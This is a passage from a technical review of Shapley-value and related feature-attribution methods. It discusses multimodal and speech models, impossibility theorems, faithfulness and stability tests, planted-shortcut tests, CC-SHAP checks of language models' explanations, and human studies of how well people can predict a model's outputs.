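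$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T\bigr)$$

and the text's value is the same with I and T exchanged. The choice of padding still affects the result, and the split makes sense as a pair of percentages only if both values are positive.

One Shapley value for the image and one for the text can't show how the two work together, even if we know that the output is 1 with both modalities and 0 with neither.

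| Case | Image alone | Text alone | Image score | Text score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| Only both together are enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If a caption names the animal in a photo, either the caption or the photo may be enough to answer "Which animal is this?" A model needs both the photo and the question to answer "What colour is the car on the left?" Each input has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both cases, but the interaction between the inputs has opposite signs. Calculating the interaction requires no model calls beyond the four used for the Shapley values.

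VTRACE scores individual tokens by tracing how information passes through the model's attention layers, including indirect paths through the words of the model's written reasoning. In one example, the answer depended on a police officer's cap. Tracing only direct effects ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, and adding up all the paths ranked it second. But when a method ranks image patches and words together, the words tend to rank above the patches. VTRACE therefore multiplies all the image scores by one number, chosen so that the image's share of the total matches its Shapley share in a two-player game between image and text. The token scores are not Shapley values, and the rescaling doesn't change the order of the patches relative to each other.

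*Tracing the Evidence* tests the rankings on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two families of open models from 2025. The test removes the highest-ranked tokens first and averages the probability of the original response over the removals, so a lower score means a better ranking. On the MMStar benchmark, VTRACE scored 0.180 when ranking images and text together, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.204. It was also ahead when ranking image patches alone, at 0.352 against 0.384. Rescaling can't affect the image-only comparison, so some of VTRACE's advantage must come from how it traces paths.

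### Linking words to parts of an image

Neither MM-SHAP nor the two-player game shows which word goes with which part of the image. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, present FIxLIP, which gives a score to every pair of players as well as to every single one. They apply it to CLIP and its successors SigLIP and SigLIP-2. These models convert an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. FIxLIP approximates the similarity for any set M of remaining patches and words as

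$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

and chooses the scores that minimise the average squared error over random masks. Each mask keeps every player with probability p. With p = 0.5, this is Faith-Banzhaf. Baniecki and colleagues prefer to be able to raise p, because an image with most of its patches missing is unrecognisable and a caption with most of its words missing is ambiguous. As expected, p = 0.7 gave better results in tests that removed up to half of the input, and p = 0.3 gave better results in tests that removed more.

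FIxLIP saves computation because these models process the image and the text separately. It can run 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts through the model and then compare every image with every text, which gives a million similarities from 2,000 runs. The similarities aren't independent, since each masked image appears in a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound implying that, in the worst case, the million similarities are only as informative as 500 independent ones. In practice, the method ran about five times faster overall than ordinary sampling. It doesn't work for models such as LLaVA, which mix image and text tokens in the same layers and need a new run for every combination. ProxySHAP doesn't need separate processing, and Thies and colleagues use it to explain a SigLIP-2 output with 2,048 model calls.

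The number of pairs is another obstacle. One version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches, so an image and a 30-token text together have 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a token, or only pairs among the 72 patches and tokens with the largest individual scores. The second option could miss a patch and a token that matter only in combination, since both may have small individual scores.

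One test of whether the scores link words to the right places uses an image made from four photographs and a text that names the objects. A good explanation should give a word positive interactions with the patches that show its object and negative interactions with the other patches. The test measures the proportion of the total absolute interaction that has the right sign. Random scores get 0.25.

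| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Shapley values do badly with four objects because each patch has only one score, no matter which word the test pairs it with. XCLIP, an existing method that scores only pairs of one patch and one word, did best with four objects. But it did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues used its scores to predict which sets of patches and words would raise or lower the similarity most. They think it did poorly because it leaves out the effects of individual patches and words, and of pairs of two patches or two words.

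The test assumes that the model links each word to the right object. In another of their examples, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch containing the word "dollar". If CLIP really makes that link, an accurate explanation should show it, but this test would count it as an error. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. When one object was named, FIxLIP scored 0.90 for SigLIP-2 and 0.83 for CLIP. SigLIP-2 may be better at linking words to objects, or FIxLIP may approximate SigLIP-2 more accurately.

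### Speech recognition from sound and lip movements

Sound raises the same question of what to put in place of a missing part. If the replacement is silence, a system that transcribes speech may treat it as a pause, which is also information. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, instead set internal features to zero after the model has partly processed the sound. They study six systems that transcribe speech from both an audio recording and a video of the speaker's lips. They acknowledge that zeros may not represent missing information perfectly, but argue that comparisons between models are fair because they treat every model the same way. The same zeros can still disrupt one model more than another. Setting a feature to zero may also leave some of the sound it represented in neighbouring features.

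*Dr. SHAP-AV* gives each audio or video feature a Shapley value for every token of the transcript. It arranges the values in a matrix, with a row for each feature and a column for each token, and summarises them in three ways. Adding up the absolute values separately for audio and video over the whole matrix gives the share of each, as in MM-SHAP. Calculating these shares for groups of columns shows how they change as the transcript progresses. Comparing rows with columns shows whether early sounds contribute to early words.

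The audio and video players need to cover the same length of time to be comparable. Whisper-Flamingo, one of the six systems, has 50 audio features per second and 25 video features, so Cappellazzo and colleagues remove its audio features two at a time.

They then added background noise to the recordings. At -10 decibels, the noise has ten times the power of the speech. On a dataset of TED talks, the audio share of most models fell from between 63% and 73% with clean sound to between 39% and 46% at that level. Auto-AVSR stayed at about 57% throughout. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to the way it combines sound and video, which uses fixed weights whatever the quality of the recording. The results for a second dataset, of BBC programmes, cover four of the models:

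| Model | Clean sound | 0 decibels | -10 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on audio, since a share of 40% or more seems high for a recording that is mostly noise. They may be right, but the measure would also count misleading audio features as use of the audio. Estimation error would pull the shares towards 50%, because there are equal numbers of audio and video players. The researchers used 2,000 coalitions and found that smaller samples gave more variable results, especially with heavy noise. Two sampling methods gave similar shares, which is reassuring, but the bias from taking absolute values would affect both.

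The shares for clean sound are also hard to interpret. Removing all video from a clean recording hardly changes the number of errors in the transcript, while removing all audio makes errors ten to a hundred times more common for most of the models. Yet video gets 27% to 37% of the credit on the TED talks. Both results can be correct, because Shapley values include coalitions in which much of the audio is missing and lip movements become useful. A video share of 30% therefore does not mean that the transcript would be 30% worse without the video.

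Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that the balance between modalities depends on each model's architecture, not on the dataset. The figures for Whisper-Flamingo don't fit this well, because its audio share at -10 decibels was about 40% on the TED talks and 88.3% on the BBC programmes. The researchers think this is because the model's video component was trained on the TED talks and not on the BBC programmes. If so, the same architecture can have very different shares depending on its training.

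The timing results are harder to explain as noise. In AV-HuBERT, another of the six systems, features from early in a recording contributed mostly to the first words of the transcript, and later features to later words. This pattern appeared for both sound and video, and was weaker but still visible at -10 decibels. Random errors would be spread evenly over the transcript, so the matrix must contain some information about which moments of the recording produced which words.

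## Whether the scores describe the model correctly

An analyst can calculate a Shapley value exactly and still draw a false conclusion from it. More model calls reduce sampling error, but they do not fix two other problems. The exact value may not reflect what the model uses, in which case the attribution is unfaithful. Even a faithful score may not support the analyst's conclusion, for example that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output.

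### What a score implies about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is unsafe in general to read a positive score as a sign that more of the feature would raise the output, or a score of zero as a sign that the output doesn't depend on the feature. Many people read scores in these ways. The paper cites a team working on clinical trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

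The problem occurs even in a model with a single input t, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Because t is the only feature, its SHAP value at t = 0.75 is the model's output there minus the average output.

| Model | Output below t = 0.5 | Output from t = 0.5 up | Average output | Output at 0.75 | SHAP value | Slope at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t | t | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 |
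| B | 0.25 | 1.5 − t | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | t | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | +1 |

Models A, B and C have the same SHAP value, but a small increase in t raises the output of A, lowers the output of B and doesn't change the output of C. Model D has a SHAP value of zero, yet it is as sensitive to t as model A. Choosing between marginal and conditional values doesn't help, because they are identical when there are no other features to fill in.

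Bilodeau and colleagues use much the same method in their proof. They keep the model's behaviour near the input the same and change it elsewhere until the average gives the score they want. This shows that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and complete, meaning that they satisfy the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The theorem also requires some background inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks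 of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell rising models from falling ones by looking only at their scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting a falling one, each measured on the model where the user's rule does worst. Whatever the rule,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

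No rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than flipping a coin, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5. In the table, the score is 0.25 for both models, so any rule that classifies model A correctly gets model B wrong.

This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold when the user knows more about the model. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can calculate a feature's slope from its score, value and average. The sign of the score alone does not reveal the sign of the slope, because a feature with a negative slope gets a positive score whenever its value is below average.

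SHAP scores can also mislead for models that were not contrived to produce this result. Bilodeau and colleagues consider simple curves such as ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If we explain the output at x = 1 against a background with mean 0 and variance 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is for 30% of these curves. Researchers have also deliberately built models whose SHAP scores hide a feature that the models use.

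In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They recorded whether increasing the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these results in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data, as might be expected, since they examine only nearby inputs. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image tests put SHAP at a particular disadvantage because the software removed groups of pixels, while the tests measured the effects of single pixels.

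None of the tests used text, and the theorem assumes that features vary continuously, whereas a small increase in the word "good" has no obvious meaning. But Shapley values can be just as misleading about deleting a word. A classifier that added up the three Shapley values for "not very good" would have the same attribution as the classifier in the earlier example. Deleting "good" would lower its score from −9 to −17 but raise the earlier classifier's score to −6.

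### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model responds to a feature, their procedure tries n random values of that feature within a range of width δ. Suppose an effect of size ε is large enough to matter, and the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. The probability of detecting the effect is then at least

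$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five model calls give a detection probability of 92%. The number of calls needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 calls.

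For text, running the model on an edited input often takes far less computation than calculating an attribution. One run on "not very" shows the effect of deleting "good" from "not very good", and swapping the names in a few hundred job applications shows whether a screening model responds to names. But the analyst has to know what to test. Shapley values can suggest which words to try, although an analyst who relies on them may overlook words whose effects cancel.

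### Features that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers from 2023 gave a score of zero to a feature that was essential to the prediction. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) review further counterexamples, in which features that could not have changed the prediction also get credit. The smallest is a model with two binary features:

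| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). When x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x2. Yet if all four inputs are equally likely, the SHAP value of x1 is 0 and that of x2 is 0.25. Adding x1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while adding it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The SHAP value of x2 comes entirely from the order in which x2 is added first, when x1 could still be 0. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models with continuous inputs and outputs.

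They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values logically guarantee the prediction. They call SHAP scores misleading if a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

The earlier reply, that Shapley values have a different target, also applies here, because learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output while x1 is unknown. But many people would take a score of 0.25 to mean that a different x2 would have changed this prediction, and the reply doesn't help a user who wants to know whether it would have.

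Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function so that it assigns a coalition 1 if its feature values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their example, x1 then gets a score of 1 and x2 gets a score of 0.

The result depends on what counts as the same prediction. If any negative score counts for "not very good", the word "not" guarantees one with or without the other two words, so it gets all the credit. If only a score of exactly −9 counts, all three words are needed to guarantee it, and each gets 1/3.

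Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, software that estimates their version of the scores. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84, for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, to zero, for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They concluded that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings, which fits the result for digits but not the one for irises.

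The comparison also can't show which ranking is better unless the reader first accepts one of the two targets. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. With a language model, a set of words might fix the answer in a few thousand altered prompts but not in the next one.

### Similar inputs and retrained models

Comparing the scores of several similar inputs can show how the score changes with the input, which a single score can't. In the one-feature example, as t goes from 0.7 to 0.8, the SHAP value rises from 0.20 to 0.30 for model A and falls from 0.30 to 0.20 for model B.

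In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a preprint about tabular data, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call SHAP values locally stable if each feature's score stays within a stated tolerance throughout a region around the input. They prove that scores carry information about the model if they come with such a region and small enough tolerances. The scores can be stable only where the model's output is also stable, because they add up to the output minus a constant.

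Even stable scores can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect when features interact. In one example from Günther and colleagues, a model predicts heart disease, and the scores for age rise with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. But raising this patient's age while keeping everything else the same lowers the predicted risk.

A two-feature model shows how this can happen. Suppose that ten more years of age raise the predicted risk by 3 points on average but lower it by 1 point for a particular patient. The marginal Shapley value of age rises by 1 point, the average of +3 and −1. The other feature's score falls by 2 points, although its value hasn't changed, so their sum falls by 1 point. A plot of the age scores alone would suggest that the patient's risk increases with age.

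A rising plot of SHAP values reliably means a rising output only if the model is at least approximately additive within the region of interest. Günther and colleagues suggest checking this by varying the feature for every patient in the region and plotting the largest and smallest changes in the output alongside the SHAP values. If those two lines are far apart, the SHAP plot is a poor guide to how the output would change for any one patient.

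In the preprint *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure the stability of attributions with a single score. They add small random noise to an input, measure the average distance d between the old and new attributions, and report 1/(1 + d), so 1 means no change. On brain recordings, motion-sensor data and electricity demand, their distances for SHAP give scores between 0.51 and 0.57.

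These figures deserve little weight. The results include a negative distance for SHAP in a related test, although the definition rules out negative distances, and the method that Sengupta and colleagues favour gets a perfect score of 1 by construction. They also acknowledge that an explanation that is the same for every input would get a perfect score, so stability is not evidence of correctness.

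Correlated features can make attributions unstable when a model is retrained. If "hot" and "air" nearly always appear together in the training texts, one training run might produce a classifier that relies mainly on "hot", and another might produce an equally accurate one that relies mainly on "air". This variation comes from differences between the models and is separate from the variation between random seeds when estimating the scores.

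*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses this situation to prove a limit on rankings of features by their overall importance. If a ranking is the same for both classifiers, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Reporting a tie avoids this problem. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, but this part of the argument is only a few lines long and easy to check. The paper's estimate that rankings are unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets needs confirmation by others.

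The proof is a reason not to conclude from a single classifier that "hot" is generally more important than "air". Each ranking can still be right about its own model, so the proof isn't an objection to explaining one particular classifier.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary output of a language model, so researchers often test attributions by removing words. A deletion test, like the one used for VTRACE, removes the highest-ranked words first and averages the scores the model gives its original answer as words are removed. An insertion test starts with all the words missing and adds them back in the same order, so a higher average is better.

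The test needs its own rule for removing words, and this rule can determine which method wins. Suppose a prompt has two words, a and b, and the model's score for its answer is 10 with both words and 0 with neither. If a mask token replaces the missing word, the score is 8 with only a and 2 with only b. If the missing word is simply deleted, the score is 2 with only a and 8 with only b. (The numbers are illustrative.)

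| Removal rule used for the attribution | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b | Deletion test using mask tokens | Deletion test using plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain deletion | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Lower test results are better, so each attribution does best on the test that uses its own removal rule, even though both attributions contain exact Shapley values for the same model and prompt. The amount of masking has a similar effect, as in Baniecki and colleagues' experiments with FIxLIP.

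Deletion and insertion tests also use only the order of the scores, not their size. Doubling the largest score in an attribution doesn't change the order of removal, so it doesn't change the result. After the first few removals, the tests also give the model off-distribution text. A good result therefore shows only that the ranking predicts the effects of removing words in one particular way. A comparison is more convincing if the same method does best under several removal rules, including some that none of the competing methods used.

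### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also test an attribution method by training a classifier to rely on a feature they choose. They insert a marker, such as a made-up word, into some of the training texts and give all of those texts the same label. The classifier learns to rely on the marker, a shortcut that has nothing to do with the task. The researchers first confirm that the marker overrides the rest of the text, then check whether the attribution method ranks the marker first.

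Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran tests of this kind on BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They tested gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME, and found that some popular versions of these methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. They did not test SHAP, so their results are only indirect evidence about SHAP.

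We can use the Shapley formula to show how SHAP could fail. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives every text containing the marker the same score. Without the marker, it scores "not very good" and its parts as in the earlier example. We add the marker to the phrase and calculate the exact Shapley values.

| Fixed score with the marker | marker | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10.75 | −7.25 | +0.75 | +5.75 |
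| 3 | +3.75 | −7.25 | +0.75 | +5.75 |

While the marker is present, no other word can affect the output. SHAP still gives large scores to "not" and "good" because it includes coalitions without the marker. The marker ranks first if the fixed score is 10, so SHAP passes the test, but it ranks only third if the fixed score is 3. Deleting one word at a time would identify the marker in both cases.

The table also shows a weakness of the test. With a fixed score of 10, SHAP passes the test even though it gives −7.25 to a word that has no effect on this output. A method that always finds planted markers might also do worse on natural text, where a prediction usually depends on many weaker cues.

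### Comparing an answer with its stated reasons

A language model's written explanation of its answer may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposes CC-SHAP, a measure of whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input.

CC-SHAP averages each input token's signed share of the credit over the tokens of the answer, does the same for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages. The later extension of MM-SHAP to generated text averages the shares in the same way. CC-SHAP is 1 if the input tokens contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and −1 if the proportions are the same but every sign is reversed. For example, if "not" and "good" have averages of −0.7 and 0.3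 for the answer and −0.3 and 0.7 for the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.42/0.58, or 0.72.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models, from GPT-2 to Falcon-40B, all now several generations old. On the three of their five tasks for which they give the main results, average scores over 100 examples ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions. For example, on a task about whether one statement follows from another, Mistral's score for explanations given after the answer was −0.08 for the base model and 0.18 for the chat model. Model size made no clear difference.

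They also ran existing tests, which edit the prompt or the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should if the explanation were faithful. Results varied widely between tests. On the task about statements, between 1% and 65% of the smaller LLaMA 2 base model's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 passed some tests every time and others never, because the edits rarely changed its answers.

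Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A model could rely on the same input words for its answer and its explanation but process them differently. CC-SHAP also doesn't measure whether the explanation's claims agree with the answer. If "not" has the largest influence on both a negative verdict and the explanation "the reviewer loved the film", CC-SHAP can be high even though the explanation contradicts the verdict.

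Errors in the Shapley values affect CC-SHAP too. Parcalabescu and Frank use only 2p + 1 coalitions for p input tokens, as in MM-SHAP. Suppose the true contributions to the answer and the explanation are identical, but each set of estimates contains independent random errors whose squares add up to as much as the squared true values. For a long prompt, CC-SHAP would then be about 0.5 instead of 1. If the squared errors added up to nine times as much, it would be about 0.1, within the range Parcalabescu and Frank found.

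CC-SHAP reportedly varies little when the whole test is repeated. But as with MM-SHAP, averaging over many examples doesn't remove bias, so noise could still have a large effect on the score.

Errors that the two lists share, by contrast, make the lists more alike. For example, if a placeholder disrupts everything the model writes after it, the disruption affects the scores for both the answer and the explanation. Using several times as many coalitions would show how much of a low CC-SHAP score is due to sampling noise, but detecting shared errors requires a different way of removing words. Either check multiplies the running time of a measure that already took Parcalabescu and Frank about four minutes per example.

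## Whether the scores help people predict a model's output

Readers can see a correct attribution and still learn nothing about how the model behaves. Lundberg and Lee's test with people recruited online measured how people divide credit when they already know the scoring rule, not whether attributions help them learn a model's behavior. In one task, three men scored 5, 4 and 0, and together won $5 because only the best score counted. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and $0 respectively. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model.

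The participants could have predicted any result from the rule alone. Someone who saw only the +1 for each symptom in the sickness task would not have guessed that curing either one raises the score. The study supports SHAP as a description of how people share credit, but it did not measure whether the scores help people predict a model's output.

### Two kinds of prediction

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output, and researchers often use it to measure how well people understand the model. In forward simulation, participants study some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output for an edited version of that input. Neither task tests whether participants can tell if the model is right, which studies of error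 detection measure.

Shapley values don't directly answer either question. To predict the effect of deleting a word, a reader would probably subtract the word's score from the output. For "not very good", which the classifier scores at -9, this gives mixed results:

| Deleted word | Shapley value | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | -19 | 10 | 24 |
| very | +2 | -11 | -12 |
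| good | +8 | -17 | -6 |

The prediction is close for "very", has the right direction but the wrong size for "not", and has the wrong direction for "good". Forward simulation takes more guesswork, because a score of -19 for "not" in this phrase may not carry over to "not bad".

### How explanations give the answer away

Participants who see the explanation of a test input may be able to work out the output from it without understanding the model. This can happen even with genuine explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which the explanation highlights the first word of a text for one output and the second word for the other. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict every output, although the highlighting contains no information about the model's reasoning.

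The efficiency axiom makes SHAP especially prone to this. In the example, a participant who sees -19, +2 and +8 only has to add them up to get -9. If the display uses colours instead of numbers, the participant can still see whether positive or negative scores dominate.

Many studies show explanations only while participants are learning how the model behaves and hide them during the test, so that participants can't work out the output by adding up the scores. In counterfactual simulation, where participants predict the output on an edited input, they can still see the explanation of the original input because its scores don't add up to the output on the edited one.

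### Predicting a text classifier

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), on text and tabular data. They tested five explanation methods, but not SHAP. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output on new examples without explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the five methods definitively improved forward predictions on text. Participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned during the test.

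Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar forward test with 30 crowdworkers and a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each person read 60 reviews, saw explanations for 40 of them, and predicted the classifier's output on the other 20. The classifier labeled about 93.5% of reviews correctly, so people could have predicted most of its outputs just by judging the reviews themselves. The researchers therefore chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

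One group saw words that LIME had highlighted, and another saw words highlighted according to the classifier's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. A control group saw random highlights. The LIME group predicted 68% of the outputs correctly, the attention group 69% and the control group 75%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Pruthi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for the difference between LIME and random highlights. If this comes from an ordinary t-test on two groups of ten, the results are compatible with predictions being anywhere from 22 points worse to 8 points better with LIME than with random highlights.

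They also trained neural networks to do the same task with far more examples. After training on 1,000 reviews without highlights, one network predicted 91.5% of the classifier's outputs. Attention highlights raised this to 93.9%, while LIME's highlights left it almost unchanged at 91.3%. The attention highlights therefore contained some information about the classifier, but a person may not be able to extract it from 40 reviews.

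These results are weak evidence about SHAP because attribution methods often highlight different words. In the same research, the tenth of words that LIME ranked highest overlapped by only 11% to 16% with the words chosen by six other methods, compared with 10% expected by chance.

### Editing the text

Arora and colleagues suspected that a few fixed examples were not enough to learn from, so they let participants experiment with a BERT classifier that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The classifier is right 89.8% of the time, but people are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few preconceptions to rely on.

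Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the classifier's output and then edited the text to make the classifier less confident, while watching its confidence change. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not change the experience the review described. During training, but not in the test, most groups also saw highlights that updated as they typed.

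The study had 173 participants in groups of about 25. It tested LIME, integrated gradients and the weights of a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT, but not SHAP. One group also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each class.

| Shown during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Drop in confidence in the test | Outputs reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
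| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Linear student | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Linear student and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No group guessed outputs significantly better than the control group, although participants saw the classifier's response to about 225 texts on average. In the editing task, Arora and colleagues estimate that the student's highlights and word lists together increased the drop in the classifier's confidence by 14.3 points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 19.9. The estimates for LIME and integrated gradients were -2.9 and +1.0 points, and both intervals included zero. Integrated gradients increased the drop by 6.7 points during training, but this benefit disappeared when the highlights were removed.

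Participants paid attention to the highlights. In the LIME group, 67% of first substitutions changed a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review. However, editing these words lowered the classifier's confidence less than editing the words that the other methods highlighted.

The word lists describe patterns across thousands of reviews, which may be why they helped with new reviews. An analyst could make similar lists with SHAP by averaging each word's scores over many texts, but Arora and colleagues did not test this.

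Arora and colleagues also ran the experiment with a logistic regression that adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw the model's actual weights correctly guessed 54.5% of its outputs, against 53.1% for a control group. The weights describe the model exactly and leave out no interactions, so this failure can't be due to an unfaithful explanation. Participants would have had to remember and add up the weights of dozens of words. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

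### A test of SHAP on house prices

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people could predict a model's output using SHAP explanations, though on tabular data. The researchers gave SHAP explanations to 22 people and LIME explanations to 24, all with experience in machine learning or data science. No group worked without explanations. The model was a neural network that sorted homes in Boston into low, medium and high price classes using five features. The researchers labelled the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what names such as "crime rate" suggested to them.

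Participants studied explanations for three homes, one from each class, and then predicted the network's output for two homes without explanations. The network misclassified both. Of the 44 answers from the SHAP group, 15 matched the network's output, 20 did not and 9 were "I do not know". In the LIME group, 20 of 48 answers matched, which was not significantly different from the SHAP group. Random guessing among the three classes would match the output a third of the time.

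According to Jalali and colleagues, 15 of the 22 SHAP participants often identified a home's correct class but failed to predict the network's classification. This was a reasonable mistake, because the network had classified all three explained homes correctly. Participants had learned something about which features go with which prices, but they had not seen the network misclassify a home.

The researchers then added explanations of misclassified homes and of homes the network had barely classified correctly. Correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since participants answered the same questions about the same two homes. The study also had no group that saw only the homes and the network's outputs, so there is no way to tell from the results whether either method helped.

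### How correct the explanation needs to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether less accurate explanations make people worse at predicting outputs. They used artificial explanations instead of SHAP so they could control how correct each one was. Participants saw a jagged line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether a simulated classifier would label the line A or B. Each line contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The heatmap indicated where to look but not whether the feature there was a peak or a valley, so it could stay visible during the test without giving away the answer.

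The 200 participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. For one group, the highlighted region covered the correct part of the line exactly. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped with the correct part by 85%, 70% or 55%.

| Overlap with the right region | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

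Prediction accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2), but the difference between full and 85% overlap could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that faithfulness can matter to readers, but even a perfect heatmap helped only some of them. In the group with full overlap, 23 of 51 participants made at least 80% of their predictions correctly, while many others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

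The results may not carry over to SHAP scores for text, where an unfaithful attribution might give small scores to many irrelevant words instead of highlighting a region slightly to one side of the right one. Every participant also saw a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues can't tell whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### How readers misread highlighted words

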